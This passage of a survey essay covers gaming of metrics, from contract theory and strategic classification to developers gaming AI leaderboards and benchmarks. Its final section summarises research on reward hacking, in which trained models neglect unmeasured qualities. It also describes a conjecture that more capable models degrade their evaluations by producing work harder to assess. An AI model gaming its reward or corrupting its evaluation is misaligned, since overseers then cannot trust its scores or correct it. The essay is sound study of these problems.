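where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, $C_{12}$ is how much work on one task raises the teacher's cost of doing more of the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task climbs. If the tasks compete for the teacher's energy, $C_{12}$ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. If work on one makes the other easier, the bonus should be larger.

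Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is sometimes zero. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care and courtesy. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without care and courtesy. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor focus entirely on punctuality. With a fixed wage, a contractor who doesn't mind a moderate amount of work will divide that work as the homeowner asks.

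In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, care and courtesy affect no feature, so $\kappa$ is 0 for both and no monotone rule can induce them. The model also excludes a fixed wage as a solution. A fixed wage is not a monotone rule in their sense, since no feature raises it, and agents in the model work only for the score. If people have other reasons to work, an evaluator facing $\kappa < 1$ can still stop rewarding the proxy.

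The theorem has a closer precedent in Hermalin and Katz's *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (1991), which is mainly about renegotiating contracts. As *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents their result, an employer can induce an action exactly when no mixture of other actions gives every outcome the same probability at a lower cost to the worker. The proof also uses duality. According to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), if pay must never fall as outcomes improve, the condition becomes that no lower-cost mixture is at least as likely to reach every outcome level. This closely resembles $\kappa$, which also compares an action with ways to do at least as well with less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan's version is new mainly because the agent can spread effort over many actions and the evaluator sees many features, whereas in the usual economic model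 one action leads by chance to one outcome.

### Cobra effects that survive full knowledge

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, cheating and copying are cobra effects, because the grade gives the student the reason to game. The evaluator in their taxonomy overlooks a cause of the metric, but Kleinberg and Raghavan's knows exactly how every action affects every feature. If $\kappa = 1$, the evaluator can use this knowledge to choose weights that give the student no reason to game. If $\kappa < 1$, the evaluator can foresee the cobra effect but cannot prevent it with any rule that rewards higher features.

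The Texarkana contractors fit the second case. Their pay depended on one feature, the gain in test score. With only one feature, $\kappa$ is below 1 whenever some kind of gaming raises that feature faster than teaching does, and drilling pupils on the answers presumably did. If so, no payment formula that rewarded higher gains could have made honest teaching the contractors' best choice. Adding a second measure might have done so, if teaching raised both measures and drilling raised only one.

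An action missing from the evaluator's list corresponds to the taxonomy's ignored additional cause. Suppose the teacher weights test and homework equally, unaware that students have found a leaked answer key. An hour of cheating with the key is worth 5 points on the test, while an hour of copying is still worth 3 on the homework. Cheating adds 2.5 points to the grade, more than studying does, so students stop studying. Once the teacher finds out, a test weight between 1/3 and 2/5 restores the incentive to study. If the key were worth 7 points, $\kappa$ would be 20/21 and no weighting would restore that incentive, so the teacher would have to get rid of the key or change the test.

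The model matches the taxonomy only partly, for two reasons. First, it has one kind of agent and no noise, so there is no correlation between proxy and goal across people that could collapse, and regressional and extremal failures cannot occur. Second, the goal does not appear in the equations. The evaluator instead supplies a list of wanted actions. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) point out in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that knowing which actions bring improvement is already causal knowledge. A mistaken belief about those actions could therefore lead to causal Goodhart. For example, a teacher who wrongly believes that copying out the textbook produces learning could design a rule that succeeds in getting students to copy it out but teaches them nothing.

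### Different students, wrong estimates and imperfect reasoning

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that all agents are alike, that the evaluator knows every $\alpha_{ji}$, and that agents respond perfectly. They suggest relaxing all three assumptions in further work.

When agents differ, there may be no linear rule that gets all of them to put in honest effort. Suppose one student has the answer key, so that cheating adds 5 and copying adds 3, while for a classmate cheating adds 3 and copying adds 5. The first student studies only if the test weight is between 1/3 and 2/5, and the second only if it is between 3/5 and 2/3, so no weight gets both to study. Both would study, however, if the grade were the lower of the two scores plus a hundredth of their total, which is a monotone rule. The guarantee that linear rules suffice therefore does not extend to groups whose members differ. Later models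 let the available moves vary between agents. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), for example, each agent can meet its own set of criteria, some by improving and others by gaming, and the evaluator tries to determine which criteria should count.

An error in $\alpha_{ji}$ matters more when the rule is close to its limits. With equal weights, studying is still optimal in the original example if the teacher believes the return to cheating is 3 and it is actually 4. With a test weight of 0.65, a true return of 3.1 is enough to make students cheat.

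Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, measured the effect of such errors in a different model, where agents climb a ladder of tests over time. Agents can either improve or game, and gaming has a lower cost per unit. In a single round with one feature, that lower cost would make $\kappa$ less than 1 and rule out honest effort. But skill partly lasts into the next round and a faked score does not, so improvement has a lower effective cost in the long run. In the main simulation, a unit of improvement costs 0.8 and a unit of gaming 0.7. Agents keep 80% of their skill each round and value the next round's rewards at 80% of the present one's, which lowers the effective cost of improvement to about 0.29.

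Huang and colleagues drew starting skills from American credit scores. They had the evaluator choose the rewards and cutoffs using one wrong estimate at a time, then simulated agents who responded according to the true values. With correct estimates, nobody gamed in the end. When the evaluator overestimated skill retention by 10%, everyone gamed, and the evaluator lost 82.4% of the achievable payoff. Underestimating the cost of improvement by 30% led to 99% gaming but a loss of only 15.2%. Overestimating how much agents care about the future by 10% led to 28% gaming and a loss of 32.8%. The opposite errors reduced the payoff by at most 0.4%. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to assume that agents forget quickly, find improvement hard and are impatient. These figures come from one set of true values, and the losses might be smaller in other settings. The two directions of error differ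 so much because agents game when a rule requires more honest effort than they find worthwhile.

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested whether people can work out the best way to divide their effort. They recruited 100 people online and asked each to advise a relative on preparing a college application that an AI system would score. Participants saw a bar chart of the true feature weights and had 10 hours to allocate. The first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each. Some participants had two features, a résumé and a cover letter, and others also had an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either roughly equal or clearly unequal.

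With equal weights, 21 of 27 participants found a best allocation for two features, and 14 of 25 did for four. With unequal weights, only 5 of 24 and 1 of 24 did. On average, people spent 2.1 hours too little on the most important feature when there were two features and 4.1 hours too little when there were four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, even though any time spent there was wasted.

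These participants knew the rule and the return to each hour, which is more than most students know, so the assumption of perfect response looks doubtful even for simple rules. However, the task offered no way to cheat, so it tested people's arithmetic rather than their choice between honest effort and gaming. Mistakes also do not always hurt the evaluator. If students treat unequal weights as more equal than they are, a test weight of 0.7 might feel like 0.6, and they would study when someone who calculated perfectly would cheat. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that such biases can either help or harm the evaluator in their own model too.

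### Who decides what counts as gaming

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the evaluator decides which actions are wanted, and others may dispute that decision. Miller and colleagues observe that calling a response gaming or improvement often expresses a moral judgement, usually that of whoever runs the system. An action can also bring improvement without being one the evaluator wants. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, give the example of a doctor who wants patients to lower their risk of heart disease through diet. Cholesterol drugs lower the risk too, so a patient who takes them is not gaming, but the doctor may still count this as the wrong kind of effort.

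The evaluator's aims may also be bad. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023), which Kleinberg co-wrote, adds society to the model as a third party with its own view of what the evaluation is for. In one example, a law graduate from a modest background applies to an elite firm that values familiarity with golf because it goes with the social class of the people already there. She is a good lawyer, takes golf lessons, and gets the job. The firm would consider the lessons gaming, since they gave her the sign of a privileged background without the background. But society wanted the firm to hire good lawyers, and it did. Laufer and colleagues argue that in such a case the evaluation deserves the scrutiny that people usually direct at the applicant. Theorem 3 cannot show whether an evaluator's aims are good, because it applies to any list of wanted actions, whether the list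 comes from a teacher or from a firm that wants to exclude outsiders.

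## 2019 to 2026: a causal test for gaming, and uses in AI evaluation

Evaluators can choose which responses they want, but whether a response raises the goal depends on cause and effect. Miller and colleagues base a definition of gaming on this. They use a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value, which can change variables downstream but not upstream.

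An agent who responds to a rule $f$ is intervening on their own features. The definition compares the average true label $Y$, which stands for the goal, before and after everyone has responded:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after agents respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

Miller and colleagues say that the rule incentivizes improvement if $I(f)$ is positive, and gaming otherwise. The label after the response is counterfactual, meaning the label the same person would have had with the new features. Since $I(f)$ is an average, it can be positive even when many individuals game, so they also define it separately for people with given features. Oddly, a rule that nobody responds to has $I(f) = 0$, and so counts as incentivizing gaming.

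In their running example, a software company screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing builds skill, this is improvement. If skilled people merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't make anyone more skilled, and the response is gaming. In both cases, the company's records would show a correlation between contributions and skill.

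### A non-causal score that raises the goal

The company can sometimes prevent gaming even if it uses features that don't cause skill. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a feature $X$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes a second feature $Z$, with independent noise added at each step. Say $X$ is practice, $Y$ is skill and $Z$ is the score on a coding test. The company looks only at $Z$, which has no effect on skill.

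An applicant who changes practice by $a_1$ and the test score by $a_2$ gains $a_2$ and pays $\tfrac{1}{2}a^{\top}Ca$. Let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The negative entries mean that raising practice and the test score together has a lower total cost than raising each separately. The best response solves $Ca = (0, 1)$, which gives $a_1 = 0.75$ and $a_2 = 1.25$. Raising only the test score by 1.25 would have a cost of about 0.98, but also raising practice by 0.75 lowers the cost to about 0.63. Skill therefore rises by 0.75, although the rule gives practice no weight.

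If the off-diagonal entries are instead positive, perhaps because practice and test preparation take up the same evenings, the best response becomes $a_1 = -0.75$, and skill falls by 0.75. The causal graph and the rule are the same as before, so predicting the direction of the change requires knowing the costs as well as the fact that the rule uses a non-causal feature.

Scoring practice directly would raise skill by 1.25 with either set of costs. But the company would have to know that practice causes skill, and it can't establish this from its data. With normally distributed noise, a graph in which skill causes both practice and test scores fits the data equally well. If that graph were correct, no rule based on these two features could change anyone's skill.

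### Designing incentives as causal discovery

Miller and colleagues state this difficulty as a theorem. Suppose a solver takes data and any cost function, and either returns a rule with $I(f) > 0$ or reports that none exists. The company knows that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. It gives the solver a cost function that makes contributions free to change and everything else prohibitively expensive. If the solver returns a rule, contributions cause skill; otherwise, skill causes contributions. One such query per link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph.

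Observational data alone generally can't determine these directions, so a method that always finds good incentives must get causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment.

The proof assumes that the links themselves are known, that the graph has no loops or hidden common causes, and that the variables are bounded. It also assumes that for every arrow, some intervention on the cause raises the average of the effect. This assumption holds for a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails if, for example, contributing makes skill more variable without changing its average.

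Miller and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that incentive design is computationally hard. It also concerns a solver that works for every cost function, including ones invented for the proof. A company that faces one real cost function may need to know much less than the whole causal graph.

### The two earlier models in causal terms

In the 2016 game, the function $h$ assigns a true label to an agent's original features. Miller and colleagues read such a function as the strongest causal model, in which features completely determine quality. On that reading, an agent who moves from $x$ to $\Delta(x)$ has the true label $h(\Delta(x))$. But the evaluator's payoff still compares the decision with $h(x)$, so it penalizes the evaluator for admitting someone who has really improved.

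In the earlier example of scores from 0 to 10 with a cutoff of 5, the 20% of applicants who start between 3 and 5 count as errors under the 2016 payoff. If they raise their scores by actually improving, they are qualified when they are admitted, and there are no errors. A cutoff of 7 also produces no errors, but it gives these applicants no reason to improve, so they remain unqualified.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has no outcome variable $Y$, so substitutability, κ, shows whether a rule can get students to study, but not whether they learn from studying.

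Efthymiou and colleagues combine effort profiles with a causal graph, so effort on one feature can also change others. Suppose a unit of effort on diet improves the diet score by 1 and, through it, the cholesterol score by 0.5. If the rule gives diet a weight of 1 and cholesterol a weight of 2, effort on diet earns 2 points, the same as a unit of effort on lowering cholesterol directly with drugs. If the two are equally hard, a little more weight on diet makes it the better choice. But patients who are unsure of the rule or the causal effects favour features whose importance they are more certain of, and these may not be the ones the doctor wants them to work on.

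### When to use only causal features

An evaluator who knows which features are causal may still lose accuracy by using only those, since other features can help with prediction. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, study when this restriction helps. In their example, a bank predicts who will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, but education might be associated with repayment only through socioeconomic background, which the bank cannot observe.

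Suppose people repay if their income plus any family support is at least 50, where support is 10 for some and 0 for others. Repayment is then uncertain only for incomes between 40 and 50. The bank lends to anyone with an income of 50 or more. If applicants will raise their income by up to 10 to get a loan, everyone in the uncertain range reaches 50 and repays. Those who started below 40 don't get loans, which they would have defaulted on, so the bank makes no errors. It still makes none if applicants are willing to raise their income by more than it expected, because anyone who reaches 50 repays.

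If applicants were willing to add only 5, some errors would remain, because the bank would turn away people between 40 and 45 who have family support. If the bank also gave weight to education, some applicants could qualify with a diploma instead of a higher income, and then default. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier that uses only causal features can reach zero error after agents adapt, provided that the hidden factor matters only in a bounded region and agents are willing to change enough to leave that region.

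The hidden factor often matters everywhere. For that case, the paper compares classifiers trained on data from before anyone adapted. If a classifier uses only causal features, its loss stays within a fixed bound after people respond, but no such bound exists if it also uses spurious features. This guarantee is about the worst case, so the classifier with more features may well predict better when people adapt only a little. In the simulations, the best classifier gave the spurious feature less weight as agents' budgets grew, and eventually none.

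These results also qualify Milli and colleagues' finding that accuracy under gaming harms the people being judged. A bank that anticipates how borrowers will respond makes loans harder to get. But if default harms borrowers enough, for example because they lose their homes, they can be better off in the long run with a rule that leads them to raise their incomes instead of gaming it.

### Developers competing on leaderboards

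In AI evaluation, the strategic agent can be the developer who enters a model on a leaderboard or the model itself, which training shapes to earn a high reward. Developers have a motive to act strategically because a high rank brings attention and customers. They also choose the training data, because most language model benchmarks supply only test questions.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe this as a game in which the benchmark's designer moves first. Each developer's model has an underlying quality, and the developer can spend resources on benchmark-specific training to raise the model's score. Rewards depend only on how developers rank against each other, whereas applicants in the 2016 game faced a fixed cutoff.

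Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 79, an extra point costs 1, and first place is worth 10 more than second. B's developer can overtake A for slightly more than 1, so it does. A's developer responds, and this continues until one developer finds the contest too expensive and stops training for the benchmark. The winner then no longer needs its own extra training, but if it cuts back, the loser can cheaply overtake it again.

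Chen and colleagues prove that if developers don't randomize, the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody does benchmark-specific training, and the ranking then reflects true quality. This equilibrium fails if any developer would gain more in reward from overtaking the model just above than the training needed to do so would cost. The abstract says without qualification that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem depends on this condition. The condition is most likely to hold where scores are close together, as on benchmarks that are nearly solved or still too hard for every model.

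Their remedy is tune-before-test, in which the designer trains every model on the same small amount of benchmark data before scoring the models. Because such training has diminishing returns, each developer would then need much more of it to gain another point.

They tested the assumptions on Qwen2.5, a family of language models in several sizes, treating size as a stand-in for quality. On Winogrande, a benchmark about working out what pronouns refer to, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking when the designer did no tuning. After the designer tuned every model for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken 384,668 extra steps. Both numbers come from curves fitted to the training results, and the larger one is a long extrapolation. The models also came from one family, so the experiment can't show how the method would rank models built in very different ways.

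Much less tuning might be enough. In one worked case, the weaker model initially needs about 14 steps to overtake the stronger one, and the higher rank is worth as much as 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues calculate that tuning both models for about four steps would deter the weaker model's developer from trying, because the stronger model learns the benchmark about three times as fast on their scale. Tune-before-test requires the designer to pay for the tuning and have permission to train every model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may also make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts.

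A developer can also train on the benchmark's own data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach the top of a leaderboard, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 if it used the mean win rate, which is the average share of rival models that a model beats. When scores are averaged, a large lead on one task can make up for weakness on another, but the win rate ignores the size of the lead. Finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard in general under the mean win rate, but they warn that it may be easy for a particular leaderboard.

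*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studies another tactic, in which a developer enters many variants of a model on a leaderboard where people vote between answers. Votes are noisy, so the highest-scoring of several equally good variants will probably be overrated. This is regressional Goodhart, which the developer makes worse by adding variants.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume instead that developers invest in real capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Each developer cares about how often its model wins comparisons. Win rates change smoothly, without the jump in reward that comes with a higher rank, so an equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough. Developers who find the same capabilities easy to improve tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths can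 specialize.

Raman and colleagues studied ratings from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, and found that developers improved most where they were furthest behind. A developer that was 10 points further behind in a category improved by 4.8 points more, on average, at its next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gaps between the leader and the 10th-, 20th- and 50th-ranked models shrank by 53%, 61% and 66%. Some developers still kept distinct strengths.

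Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused this convergence. Their formal model has no separate gaming action, so it can't distinguish AI models that became better from those whose developers learned what voters like. Usage data offer a partial check. Models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of the traffic that the researchers could match on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but customers may choose models because of their rank.

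### Trained models as agents

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) treats the trained model as the agent. Reward hacking means exploiting gaps in an evaluation to score well without doing what the designer wanted. In this setup, the model divides limited effort among several qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The model has partly adopted the designer's goal, and a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how much the reward, rather than that goal, drives its behaviour.

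If $w_i$ is the true importance of quality $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the reward, the model acts as if the quality's importance were

$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if measured}, \qquad (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if not.}$$

Suppose two qualities are equally important but only one is measured, the reward gives that one its true weight, and $\lambda$ is one half. The unmeasured quality then counts half as much as the measured one. If each quality grows with the square root of effort, the model spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other, although an even split would be best. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities get too little effort whenever $\lambda$ is above 0, provided that every quality gets some effort and returns to effort diminish.

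They also offer an index that predicts which measured qualities will get too much or too little effort, based on whether the reward overweights or underweights them. The index is less reliable than the theorem. If the reward in the example gave the measured quality only 0.8 of its true weight, the index would predict too little effort on that quality, but the quality would still get 76% of the effort.

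This theorem is compatible with Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a rule can induce effort the evaluator cannot see, because the two models differ. In Wang and Huang's model, each kind of effort improves only one quality, so effort on an unmeasured quality raises no measured feature, and κ for that effort is 0. In the classroom example, learning is also unmeasured, but studying raises two measured scores.

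Wang and Huang recognize that one kind of effort can improve several qualities, but they claim without proof that unmeasured qualities will still be somewhat neglected unless they are perfectly correlated with measured ones. The classroom is a counterexample. Cheating raises the test score without producing learning, so the correlation is imperfect, but with the right weights students still spend all their time studying.

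They expect the problem to grow as models gain tools, because each tool can interact with every other. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 40 tools create at least 820. An evaluator who can check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 24% with 40.

Wang and Huang add that one overall score can't solve this, since it measures only a single dimension. But in their model, the designer's goal is a weighted sum of all the qualities. A reward equal to that sum would be a single number and still cause no distortion, because it would leave no quality out.

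So far the evaluation has stayed fixed. Wang and Huang call it the "Campbell regime" when the agent also degrades the evaluation, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. This corresponds to the part of Campbell's law about corrupting the process that an indicator is meant to monitor. They conjecture that a model starts to degrade the evaluation above some capability threshold, when doing so brings larger returns than further honest work. Beyond that point, a more capable model could leave the designer worse off. They give a partial argument for the threshold but no proof.

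All of this depends on treating a trained model as an agent that best responds. Wang and Huang require only that the model behave as if it were maximizing an objective of the kind they describe, not that it want a high reward or calculate how to get one. An applicant reads a published rule and plans a response, but a model need not know its reward, because training adjusts it toward whatever scored well. Calling the result a best response assumes that training found the highest-scoring behaviour the model could produce. A model may fail to game the reward simply because it never tried a certain trick during training. It may also keep behaving as before when the designer changes the reward, until someone retrains it.

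Wang and Huang suggest testing the assumption with a consistency check from consumer theory. The experimenter varies the total effort available to a model and the effort each quality requires. If the model chooses A when B was also within its effort limit, it should not choose B in another trial where A takes less effort than B. Passing would show that some objective fits the model's choices, though not necessarily a mixture of the reward and the designer's goal. To estimate $\lambda$, they would compare the model's behavior with and without evaluation, which works only if the model can distinguish the two situations. They leave these experiments to future work.
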